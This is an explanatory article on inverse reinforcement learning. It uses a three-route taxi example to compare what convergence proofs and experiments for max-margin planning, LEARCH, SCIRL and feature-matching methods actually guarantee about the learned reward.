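# Convergence proofs and experimental evidence in inverse reinforcement learning

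## What inverse reinforcement learning computes and what a proof about it can promise

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. It takes a record of behaviour, such as the routes a taxi driver took, and produces a reward function. This function assigns a number to each situation, with higher numbers for situations the driver prefers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. According to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022), he asked which reward an agent is optimising, given its behaviour in varying circumstances, the information it receives and a model of its environment.

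People use inverse reinforcement learning because rewards are hard to write by hand, and demonstrating the behaviour is easier. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians, and Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could specify the right weight for each, even though they could drive well. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists several successes, including a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from a reward over 24 features, which was inferred from an expert pilot's flying.

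Some of the algorithms have a proof, often called a convergence proof, while others are supported mainly by experiments. The proofs establish quite different things, and several would hold even if the learned reward were badly wrong.

### Decisions, policies and rewards

The expert's situation is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the car is), actions (left, right, straight on) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action together. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

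A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the average discounted reward it collects. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a policy with the highest value. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of an expert's states and actions, and tries to infer the unknown reward.

Much of the theory narrows the unknown down by assuming a linear reward. The designer lists k features of a state, φ₁ to φₖ, and supposes that

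R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

so that only the weights w are missing. Each policy π then has a vector of feature expectations, the discounted sums of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is w · μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same value under every reward that is linear in those features. Many of the field's proofs rely on this fact. The expert's policy is unknown, so the learner estimates the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations.

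### A driver with three routes

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues) used the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers over more than 100,000 miles as demonstrations. A smaller version of the problem, with one driver, three routes and two features, keeps what matters here. Each trip is a single decision, so discounting has no effect and the feature expectations are plain averages.

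| Route | Speed | Scenery | Trips out of ten | Driver's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.47 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3.47 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.77 |

Averaged over the ten trips, the features come to (0.48, 0.48). The last column, which is hidden from the learner, comes from true weights of about (3.47, 3.47), or exactly 5 times the natural logarithm of 2 for each feature. The driver chooses each route with probability proportional to e raised to its reward, so he usually takes a better route but sometimes a worse one. For the three routes, e raised to the reward is 32, 32 and 16, which gives probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, uses the same exponential rule in a method for noisy and imperfect demonstrations. The ten trips conveniently match the probabilities exactly, but a driver with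 these probabilities would produce a 4–4–2 split in only about 8% of ten-trip samples.

### Guess, solve, compare, adjust

Arora and Doshi fit many inverse reinforcement learning methods into one template. Such a method starts with some reward and finds the best policy under it by solving the decision problem. It then compares that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the reward to shrink the difference, and repeats the process until the difference is small enough. Most of the computing time goes into solving the decision problem, which has to be done in full after every adjustment.

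With three routes one can run the loop by hand. Take the plainest adjustment there is: add to the weights the driver's average features minus the features of the currently best route. (Let ties go to B.) Starting from weights (1, 0), the best route is A, with features (1, 0). That is 0.52 too much speed and 0.48 too little scenery, so the weights move to (0.48, 0.48). Now A and B tie, B wins the tie, and the weights move to (0.96, −0.04); then A is best again, and they move to (0.44, 0.44). The see-saw goes on, losing 0.04 from each weight every two rounds, until after 25 rounds the weights stand at (0, 0). From there the loop repeats itself every five rounds:

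| Weights | Best route | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | B, in a three-way tie | (+0.48, −0.52) |
| (0.48, −0.52) | A | (−0.52, +0.48) |
| (−0.04, −0.04) | C | (+0.08, +0.08) |
| (0.04, 0.04) | B, tied with A | (+0.48, −0.52) |
| (0.52, −0.48) | A | (−0.52, +0.48) |

The algorithm chooses route A in two rounds out of five, B in two and C in one. A learner that picks one of these five answers at random before each trip takes the routes in exactly the driver's proportions, and its average features are (0.48, 0.48). However, the weights circle around zero and never come near (3.47, 3.47).

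This happens because the "solve" step assumes the driver always chooses the best route. Such a driver would use all three routes only if they were equally good. A and B are equally good when both weights have the same value, w. C is then worth 0.8w, which equals w only if w is zero. Under this assumption, the only linear reward that explains the trips is zero everywhere.

### Why the demonstrations do not settle the reward

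If the reward is zero in every state, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell noticed this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which gave the field its first methods. They used the term degeneracy for the general problem that a large set of rewards makes the observed behaviour optimal. Doubling a reward, for example, leaves its optimal policies unchanged, as does adding the same constant to the total reward of every route.

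Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two rewards induce the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can tell them apart. They add that this ambiguity matters only if the candidate rewards lead to different results in their intended use. For example, someone who wants only a good policy for the same task can accept any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

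An algorithm that returns a single reward needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms worse ones by the largest margin. A later family of methods picks the most random policy that fits the demonstrations. Both rules are reasonable, but the designer chooses them without evidence from the demonstrations.

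### Convex, strongly convex, stationary

The hand-run loop has an objective behind it. Let G(w) be the reward of the best route minus the driver's average reward, both at weights w:

G(w) = max(w₁, w₂, 0.4w₁ + 0.4w₂) − 0.48w₁ − 0.48w₂.

Each adjustment was a step downhill on G. Because the steps had a fixed size, the weights circled the minimum instead of reaching it. Steps that shrink at a suitable rate would make the weights converge to (0, 0), where G is zero, and a proof of that convergence would be correct.

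G is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. In symbols, G(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λG(x) + (1 − λ)G(y) for all x and y and every λ between 0 and 1. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, but the function may have more than one minimiser, or none. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves that the number of minimisers is zero, one or infinite. For example, eˣ has none because it keeps decreasing as x decreases, while a convex function with a flat bottom has infinitely many. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) cautions that when there are many minimisers, one cannot expect gradient descent to approach any particular one. Two runs of the same algorithm could then end at different rewards that score equally well on the algorithm's objective.

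A strongly convex function curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so it has exactly one minimum. G is made of flat facets and is not strongly convex; its single minimum is a feature of this example. According to the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023), adding a positive multiple of the squared length of the weights makes any convex function strongly convex. This should slightly worry anyone who hopes to learn the driver's reward, because the added term guarantees a unique answer even when the trips don't determine one.

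A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero, so a method that follows the gradient stops there. The *Lecture Notes* (2026) on convex optimisation show that every stationary point of a differentiable convex function is a global minimum. Without convexity, a stationary point may be a local maximum, a saddle point or a local minimum with a much lower one nearby. For example, the slope of x³ is zero at x = 0, but that point is neither a local maximum nor a local minimum.

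### Six guarantees

Proofs about inverse reinforcement learning fall into six kinds, according to what they establish.

| Guarantee | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Optimisation | The algorithm approaches an optimum, or a stationary point, of its own objective |
| Matching | The learned policy's feature expectations equal the expert's, exactly or within a stated error |
| Performance | The learned policy earns nearly as much as the expert, or more, under the expert's unknown reward |
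| Statistical | The error that comes from having only finitely many demonstrations stays below a bound |
| Recovery | The learned reward equals the expert's, up to a stated set of harmless changes |
| Transfer | The learned reward still produces good behaviour when the environment changes |

None of the first four implies recovery or transfer. For example, suppose a landslide closes route A. Under the driver's own reward, B is now worth 3.47 and C is worth 2.77, so a reward that transfers has to lead to choosing B.

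An algorithm that provably minimises G has an optimisation guarantee, but it ends at weights of (0, 0), which give no reason to prefer B to C.

Although the five-round cycle matches the driver's features exactly, its weights average (0.2, −0.2), which represents a dislike of scenery that the driver does not have. Under those weights, C is worth 0 and B is worth −0.2, so the learner chooses C.

For performance, the example is a learner with weights (1, 0). While A is open, it always takes A and earns 3.47 by the driver's true reward, more than the driver's average of 3.33. When A is shut, its weights give C a reward of 0.4 and B a reward of 0, so it again takes the wrong road, C.

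In the statistical case, a different driver never errs and takes A on all of a million trips, so the estimate of this driver's feature expectations is very accurate. Weights of (1, 0) and (1, 0.9) both make A the best route, so both fit all the trips. But when A is shut, the best route is C under the first pair and B under the second.

If the expert's reward is linear in the listed features, a policy's performance is w · μ(π), so matching the expert's features exactly gives equal performance. Matching them approximately gives approximately equal performance if the weights are bounded. Abbeel and Ng reach their result this way, and they acknowledge that their algorithm may never find the expert's reward and that its guarantee does not depend on finding it. Performing well does not require matching features, since the learner that always takes A outperforms the driver without matching the driver's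 features at all.

Recovering a reward is also different from transferring it to a new environment. A recovery proof leaves some changes to the reward open, such as potential shaping, which doesn't alter the optimal behaviour in a given environment. Those changes may matter in another environment, and surveys sometimes overlook this possibility. Adams and colleagues write that a learned reward is independent of the environment's dynamics, so one can compute a new policy after the dynamics change without new demonstrations. But the quality of that policy depends on which of the many fitting rewards the algorithm returned. The survey cites experiments by Piot, Geist and Pietquin in which learning a reward clearly beat copying the policy once the dynamics had changed, which is evidence that learned rewards often carry over. In the same experiments, estimating the reward made performance worse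 when the rewards were complicated and the dynamics were unchanged.

### What "constraint satisfaction" means here

Some methods come with a proof that their solution satisfies a constraint. In inverse reinforcement learning, this constraint is normally a condition in the optimisation problem, not a safety limit such as a maximum speed or a forbidden zone. The condition is usually that the learned policy's feature expectations equal the expert's. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, recovers the reward through a "feature-matching constraint". In the terms of the table above, a proof that such a constraint holds is a matching guarantee.

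A learner that satisfies the feature-matching constraint is as safe as the expert was. In one of the driving styles that Abbeel and Ng demonstrated in their simulator, the driver tried to hit as many other cars as possible. The collision feature averaged 0.1167 for the demonstrator and 0.1332 for the learned controller, so the controller matched the demonstrator fairly closely but collided slightly more. The word "constraint" can also mean a limit that an expert respects and a learner might infer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the separate field that studies these limits.

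### Labels in the survey literature

A practitioner choosing a method will probably first see these proofs summarised in a phrase, and the same phrase can refer to different guarantees. In Arora and Doshi's survey, a table of the foundational methods lists "provable convergence" as the notable aspect of two of them. One is maximum margin planning, which finds its weights by solving a quadratic program, so the phrase is most naturally read as an optimisation guarantee. The other method treats the expert's actions as labels for a classifier. For that method, the survey's text describes a performance guarantee, which bounds how far the learned behaviour is from optimal provided that the classification errors are small.

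The label "sample bounds" refers to the max-margin method of Abbeel and Ng. The bound gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for the learned policy to earn, with high probability, a reward within a chosen margin of the expert's. It is therefore both a statistical guarantee and a performance guarantee. Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about the reward weights, so the bound is not a count of the demonstrations needed to learn the reward.

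Other entries in the column are even less relevant to whether the learned reward can be trusted. One method has the "first bound on iteration complexity", which limits how many times the loop runs but doesn't show that the final reward is the expert's. The entry for maximum entropy learning, "low learning bias", describes how the method chooses among the behaviours that fit, and names no theorem. Inverse learning error, the survey's preferred measure of accuracy, compares what the expert's policy and the learned policy earn under the true reward. It doesn't measure the learned reward itself, so the learner that always takes A would do very well on it.

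## Strongly convex objectives: maximum margin methods

Ng and Russell's rule, which picks the reward that puts the expert furthest ahead of the alternatives, becomes a linear program: an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Suppose the expert takes action a₁ in every state. (Renaming the actions makes this true of any policy that never randomises.) The expert's values are then V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where P₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁. Action a₁ is optimal if the states it leads to are on average worth at least as much as those that any other action a leads to. Fischer (2012) writes the condition as

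(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

and notes that a reward of zero, or any other constant, satisfies it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell therefore add an objective. They maximise the gap between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over the states, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, and they keep every reward within a fixed limit.

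In a version of this for the three routes, the driver takes A on every trip, the reward is linear, and the weights lie between −1 and 1. Route A's reward exceeds B's by w₁ − w₂ and C's by 0.6w₁ − 0.4w₂, and the program maximises the smaller of these margins minus the penalty. The solution is (1, −1) for λ below 0.4, (1, 0) for λ between 0.4 and 0.6, and (0, 0) for λ above 0.6. At exactly 0.4, every pair of weights between (1, −1) and (1, 0) is equally good. The solution therefore jumps as λ changes and is not always unique, and the trips provide no basis for choosing λ.

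### Margins that grow with the mistake

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) changed both the margin and the penalty. The designer supplies a loss L(y), which measures how bad it is to follow path y instead of the expert's path. On a map, the loss can be the number of cells that y visits and the expert's path does not. The expert's path must beat every alternative by at least that alternative's loss, so the required margin is larger for paths that differ more from the expert's.

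Often no weights satisfy all of these conditions, so the method tolerates violations at a price. With equal weight on each demonstration and a linear price, the objective is

c(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ maxᵧ ( w·fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y) ) − w·fᵢ(yᵢ) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Here yᵢ is the i-th demonstration and fᵢ(y) is the vector of feature totals along path y. The bracketed hinge term is zero when the demonstration beats every other path by the required margin, and otherwise equals the largest shortfall. It is never smaller than the loss of the path the learner would choose under w, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the imitation error. The last term, the regulariser, penalises large weights.

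The objective is convex but has kinks, where there is no gradient. At a kink the algorithm uses a subgradient, which is the slope of any flat surface that touches the graph at that point and nowhere rises above it. Starting from zero weights, each round has four steps:

1. Add the loss to the current reward, which makes the wrong paths look better than they are.
2. Run a planner to find the best path y* under this inflated reward.
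3. Compute the subgradient g, which is the average of fᵢ(y*) − fᵢ(yᵢ) over the demonstrations, plus λw.
4. Replace w by w − αg, where α is the step size, and move the result back inside any limits on the weights.

This is the loop from the route example, except that the planning step includes the loss and the weights shrink slightly in every round. A quadratic programming solver could also solve the whole problem, but Ratliff and colleagues preferred the loop because it can use a fast specialised planner such as A*, a standard shortest-path search, on maps too large for a general solver.

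### What the convergence theorem promises

Theorem 1 of the 2006 paper concerns a constant step size α of at most 1/λ. It assumes that in some region around the minimum w* every subgradient has length at most C. The weights then converge at a linear rate to a region around w* whose radius is at most √(αC²/λ), which is itself at most C/λ. The proof rests on the inequality

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)ᵗ⁺¹ ‖w₀ − w*‖² + αC²/λ.

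"Linear rate" means that the first term on the right shrinks by the same factor in every round. The second term doesn't shrink, so the theorem's optimisation guarantee covers only convergence to a neighbourhood of the minimum. With steps of size r/t in round t, for some positive constant r, the weights converge to the minimum itself, but at a slower, sublinear rate.

For the driver who always takes A, let the loss be 1 for either other route and let λ be 0.1. The hinge term is zero when w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 and 0.6w₁ − 0.4w₂ ≥ 1. The optimum is the shortest weight vector that meets both conditions, (0.6, −0.4)/0.52, or about (1.15, −0.77). Only the second condition, which compares A with C, is binding. Route C shares some of A's speed, so the shortest vector that separates the two by the required margin gives speed a positive weight and scenery a negative one.

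Subgradients here have length at most 1.7 as long as the weight vector is no longer than about 2.8. With a step size of 0.01, the guaranteed region has radius √(0.01 × 1.7²/0.1), or about 0.54, which is large compared with a weight of −0.77. The bound is pessimistic in this case, since weights that start from zero come within 0.01 of the optimum after about 215 rounds and stay there.

### Where the single answer comes from

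*(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, a follow-up paper by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, states that its objectives are strongly convex "because of their regularization term". Without that term, the objective for the driver who always takes A has infinitely many minimisers, including weights of (2, 0), (3.5, 2.5) and (10, 9), which all bring the hinge to zero. The regulariser selects the one closest to the origin, but the driver's trips contain no evidence that his true weights are small.

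The selection matters once someone uses the reward for anything new. In the table below, the trips and λ = 0.1 are fixed, and the designer's other choices vary. Weights are in the original units.

| Designer's choice | Learned weights | Worth of B | Worth of C | Route chosen if A is shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise distance from (0, 0), loss 1 for B and C | (1.15, −0.77) | −0.77 | 0.15 | C |
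| The same, but loss 0.4 for C | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | C |
| As in the first row, with scenery in units ten times smaller | (0.04, −2.44) | −2.44 | −0.96 | C |
| Penalise distance from (3, 3), loss 1 for B and C | (3.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.4 | B |

The last row is a legitimate use of the method. Ratliff and colleagues recommend regularising around a prior belief about the weights when the designer has one. A designer who believes that the driver likes both speed and scenery gets the opposite decision after the landslide, from the same data and with an equally valid convergence proof. The third row is more awkward. The choice of units changes the driver's inferred preference from mostly liking speed to mostly disliking scenery, though nobody thinks of that choice as a belief about the driver.

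### Ten mixed trips

When the driver always takes A, the loss term rules out the zero reward. At zero weights the three routes tie, so the loss term puts B and C above A, and the objective is 1, compared with about 0.1 at the optimum. Raising λ shortens the weight vector but never makes it zero.

With the original ten trips (four by A, four by B, two by C), the loss term fails to do this. At zero weights each trip has a hinge term of 1, so the objective is 1. Weights of (1, 0) reduce the loss on the A trips but increase it so much on the others that the objective rises to 1.33. The driver's true weights of (3.47, 3.47) give 2.34, or 1.14 without the regulariser, which is still worse than the 1 at zero weights. The unique optimum is (0, 0), so by the theorem the algorithm converges to a reward that explains none of the driver's choices.

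With these features and a loss of 1 for every wrong route, the zero reward is optimal for every positive λ whenever no route accounts for more than half of the trips, so the result doesn't depend on the even split between A and B. The subgradients at zero cancel exactly when each demonstrated route's trips can be paired off against trips by other routes, which is possible as long as no route has a majority. Squaring the hinge terms, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, doesn't change the result, because all the terms are equal at zero. More data doesn't help either, because the proportions settle near 40%, 40% and 20% as trips accumulate, which makes the zero reward more certain.

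The method looks for weights that make the demonstrated route clearly the best one, but this driver has no clearly best route. The first hand-run loop ended at zero for much the same reason, and adding a loss and a regulariser has not fixed the problem.

### A bound on mistakes

The 2006 paper has a second theorem, for a learner that sees one planning problem at a time. In each round the learner chooses a path, then sees the correct one and adjusts its weights. The theorem assumes that the features have length at most 1 and that some perfect weight vector w* exists, meaning one that would have brought the hinge term to zero in every round. Over n rounds the total loss is then at most

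(1/λ)(1 + ln n) + nλ‖w*‖².

Choosing λ to balance the two terms gives a bound proportional to ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). Because this grows more slowly than n, the average loss per round goes to zero. The paper's balanced bound omits a factor of 2 from the substitution, which doesn't affect the growth rate. This choice of λ requires knowing n and ‖w*‖ in advance.

For the driver who always takes A, the vector (1.15, −0.77) is perfect and has length 1.39. With the factor of 2 included, the theorem gives a bound of at most about 247 wrong routes in 1,000 trips and about 10,700 (roughly 1%) in a million. No perfect vector exists for the driver with mixed trips, because A would have to beat B by 1 on some days and lose to it by 1 on others.

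The follow-up paper drops the condition and adds the total hinge loss of the best available vector to the bound. This is an improvement when the demonstrations are nearly consistent, but on the mixed trips the average hinge loss is never below 1, so the bound permits a mistake on every trip. Ratliff and colleagues also show that for independent examples, the average of the weight vectors seen in training has, with high probability, an expected loss on new examples close to the average hinge loss in training. This guarantee applies to the designer's imitation loss. None of these results involves the expert's own reward, and the 2006 paper describes the method as agnostic about whether the expert has a real reward function at all.

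### Roads, trees and rooftops

The experiments in the 2006 paper test whether a robot's path planner can learn to imitate a person on new maps. The planner uses A* on a grid where each cell connects to its eight neighbours. In the first experiment, the features came from the colours of a satellite image. Someone drew one example path that kept to the road and another that stayed among the trees for cover, and the method learned a separate cost map from each. On a different part of the map, the planner followed roads when using the first cost map and kept to the trees when using the second. Learning two different rewards from the same terrain is decent evidence that the method picked up something about the demonstrator's aims, though the paper shows this with pictures and gives no success rate.

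In the second experiment, a helicopter scanned the ground with a laser. On held-out terrain the learned paths often matched the desired ones, and where they didn't, they still avoided buildings and tended to follow roads rather than grass. Ratliff and colleagues compared maximum margin planning with two alternatives. The first, a classifier that predicted the next move from local features, was right on 70% to 85% of individual moves but produced poor paths, because small errors add up over a long route. The second was a cost function fitted to regions that a trainer had labelled by hand as low, medium or high cost. The trainer had already seen the cost maps learned by maximum margin planning, which should have helped. The resulting maps looked sensible, but the planner did clearly worse with them than with the maximum margin maps.

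These comparisons support learning costs through the planner. They can't show that the learned costs match the demonstrator's, because nobody knows the true costs behind a line that a person draws on a satellite photograph. Held-out terrain from the same site is also a fairly easy test of transfer, because its roads and trees look the same as those in the training terrain.

### Nonlinear costs

The linear method needs good features, and designing them can take longer than any other part of the project. *Learning to Search*, by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, describes LEARCH, a family of algorithms that learns a nonlinear cost instead. In each round, LEARCH plans with the current costs, then fits an ordinary regression model that is positive where the planned path went and negative where the expert went. It adds a multiple of this model to the logarithm of the cost. Updating the logarithm keeps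 all costs positive, as A* requires, and allows some terrain to be hundreds of times more expensive than other terrain.

LEARCH drops the squared penalty on the weights, which was the source of strong convexity, and relies on stopping early to keep the cost function simple. Most of the convergence theory therefore no longer applies. The remaining guarantee is that each update points in a direction in which a small enough step lowers the objective. This is much weaker than Theorem 1, because the objective can keep decreasing by ever smaller amounts and still stay well above the minimum. The proof also assumes that the algorithm can follow the exact gradient, whereas in practice the regression model only approximates it. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question of when the algorithm should do well to future work.

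Two practical fixes move the algorithm further from the theory. People often steer further around obstacles than any cost function could justify, so the algorithm keeps lowering costs without ever making the demonstrated path optimal. The first fix stops this drift by rescaling the path counts before comparing them. The second treats the expert's path as a corridor and uses the lowest-cost path inside it as the target. This makes the objective non-convex, so it can have poor local minima, although the authors found every minimum they reached satisfactory once they had more than a few examples.

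On the evidence they report, the version with less theory works better. On one satellite map the linear method found costs so nearly uniform that the planner just took the shortest path, while a LEARCH variant with the same features imitated the expert well within six rounds. LEARCH then supplied cost maps for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle, over more than 600 km of monitored autonomous driving. In two direct comparisons Crusher drove the same course with a learned map and with a map that engineers had tuned by hand:

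| Test | Map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1 | Hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2 | Learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2 | Hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |

The learned maps led to slightly longer routes with 23% and 15% less total cost. The costs in the table come from the vehicle's onboard perception system, which engineers had built separately over several years, so the routes were not scored with the costs LEARCH had learned. Two courses are a small sample, but the experiment tested the effects of the learned maps in the field, and neither of the 2006 theorems can replace such a test.

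### Matching the policy instead

Another way to avoid the zero reward is to train the learner to choose each action as often as the expert does. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2007) minimise the squared difference between the learner's action probabilities and the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. To compute the learner's policy, they solve the decision problem under the current reward, then give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions.

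With β = 1, this is the rule that generated the ten trips. The loss is zero only at the true weights, (3.47, 3.47). However, the loss is not convex, because it always lies between 0 and 2, and a convex function that is bounded over the whole plane must be constant. At weights of (20, 0), the learner takes A almost every time and the loss is 0.56, but the slope is less than 0.00001, so a plain gradient method would barely change the weights.

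Neu and Szepesvári prove that the optimal values change at a bounded rate as the reward's parameters change, and that the gradient exists everywhere except on a set of measure zero. Because many rewards give the same policy, they use natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy. They do not prove that the algorithm converges.

Their experiments compared natural gradients with Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm, which differs from maximum margin planning, on a 10 × 10 grid with a known reward over five random features. With the original features, the average error was 0.005 for natural gradients and 0.047 for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Adding noise to the features raised the errors to 0.016 and 0.247. This error is the policy difference that the new method is designed to minimise, which favours it, though Abbeel and Ng's algorithm was allowed to report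 its best policy from 100 rounds. The researchers also criticise Abbeel and Ng's algorithm for depending on the scale of the features. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell concede that linear maximum margin planning has the same weakness, as the third row of the route table shows.

### Learning a reward by classification

All of these algorithms solve a decision problem in every round. Klein, Geist and colleagues avoid this with SCIRL, the method they introduce in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*. For each state s and action a, SCIRL first estimates μ(s, a), the discounted features that follow from taking a once and then behaving like the expert. If the reward is w·φ(s), the value of acting this way is w·μ(s, a). SCIRL then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the expert's action as the one with the highest w·μ(s, a), and the classifier's weights are the reward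 weights.

The error bound for the learned reward R is

0 ≤ E[V*(s) − Vᴱ(s)] ≤ C_f/(1 − γ) · ( ε_Q + ε_c · 2γ‖R‖/(1 − γ) ).

The left side is how far the expert falls short of the best possible policy under R, averaged over the states the expert visits. On the right, ε_c is the share of those states in which the classifier picks the wrong action, ε_Q measures the error in the estimated features, and ‖R‖ is the largest absolute reward. C_f measures how much more often other policies could visit a state than the expert does, and is at least 1. In the best case, with C_f = 1, perfect feature estimates, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, a classifier that errs in 1% of states gives a bound of 1.8. This bound is informative because values then lie between −10 and 10, so the shortfall could be as large as 20. At an error rate of about 11%, the bound reaches 20 and no longer rules out any possible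 shortfall.

This result evaluates the expert under the learned reward, so it is not a performance guarantee, which would evaluate the learner under the expert's reward. A reward of zero trivially makes the left side zero. Klein and colleagues reply that zero weights would leave the classifier guessing at random, with the worst possible error rate, and that this is very unlikely. Their reply is fair for an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, as their theory assumes, but the driver with mixed trips does not. For a single choice of route, the margin-based classifier they use has the same objective as maximum margin planning, so it returns (0, 0) and guesses wrong two times out of three.

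In practice, SCIRL also needs feature estimates for actions that the expert never took, and recordings of the expert contain no data about those. It can get these estimates by assuming that a wrong action only delays the expert's next move by one step. Klein and colleagues report good results with this assumption in a driving simulator, but acknowledge that their analysis does not cover it. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) compared the SCIRL bound with one for a classifier that copies the expert's actions directly, and asked when estimating a reward is worthwhile, given that one must still solve a decision problem to get a policy.

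## Matching the expert's average features: projection and game methods

Abbeel and Ng's method of 2004 has the performance guarantee that SCIRL lacks, and it gets there by matching the expert's feature expectations.

### Why equal features mean equal earnings

Suppose the expert's reward is w*·φ(s), and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. If a policy π has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, then

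|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second step holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1. The bound holds for every such w*, so the learner doesn't need to know which one is the expert's. A guarantee that a policy matches the expert's average features is therefore also a guarantee on its performance, and the remaining work is to find such a policy.

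The limit on the weights only fixes the units of reward, but those units affect how to interpret ε. The taxi driver's true weights, (3.47, 3.47), have length 4.9. A learner whose average features are 0.1 away from his could therefore earn up to 0.49 less per trip than his average of 3.33.

The assumption that reward is linear in the listed features is stronger. Suppose a second road is as fast and as dull as route A but passes a school. The driver counts that as a loss of 2, so he never takes it. If the designer's list of features leaves out schools, both roads have features (1, 0). A learner that takes the school road on 40% of trips, B on 40% and C on 20% matches the driver's average features exactly but earns 0.8 less reward per trip than the driver.

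If the listed features can express the true reward to within a small error in each state, the loss is at most proportional to that error, which Abbeel and Ng describe as graceful degradation. But the constant of proportionality can be large. It is 2/(1 − γ) in the corresponding theorem in Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), because the error can recur at every step and can lower the learner's reward while raising the expert's. With γ = 0.99 the constant is 200, so a missing feature worth at most 0.01 per step can cause a total loss of up to 2.

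The argument also assumes that the learner can do what the expert does. If both have the same actions in the same environment, some policy matches the expert's average features, since the expert's own policy does. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game where this fails because the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. Collecting stars then most clearly separates the human from the learner, so the algorithm rewards it. A learner trained on that reward may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. The inequality still holds, but ε never gets small.

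### Max-margin and projection

Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms for finding a matching policy, and both start from an arbitrary one.

The max-margin version keeps a list of the policies found so far, π₀ to πᵢ₋₁, and looks for the weights that put the expert furthest ahead of all of them:

maximise t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for every j, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

This is the same quadratic program that a support vector machine (a standard classifier) solves to separate one point from several others. It requires the expert to outperform only the policies on the list, whereas maximum margin planning requires a margin over every possible path. The algorithm then adds the best policy under the new weights to the list and repeats until the margin t is at most ε.

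At that stage, for any true reward within the limits, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert. Which one depends on the unknown reward. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or mix them by picking one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members' feature expectations, and some choice of probabilities brings them within ε of μ_E. With k features, the mixture needs at most k + 1 policies.

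The projection version needs no quadratic program. It keeps a single point x, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and repeats four steps until the mismatch is at most ε:

1. Set the weights to the remaining mismatch, w = μ_E − x.
2. Find the best policy under w, and call its feature expectations y.
3. Move x along the line towards y until it is as close as possible to μ_E. The fraction of the way is α = (y − x)·(μ_E − x)/‖y − x‖².
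4. Give the new policy probability α in the mixture, and multiply the other probabilities by 1 − α.

### The projection method on three routes

The driver's average features are (0.48, 0.48). Start with a learner that always takes route C, and let ties go to B as before:

| Round | Weights | Mismatch | Best route | Probability given to it | New average features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.080, 0.080) | 0.113 | B, tied with A | 3.1% | (0.388, 0.418) |
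| 2 | (0.092, 0.062) | 0.111 | A | 5.6% | (0.422, 0.395) |
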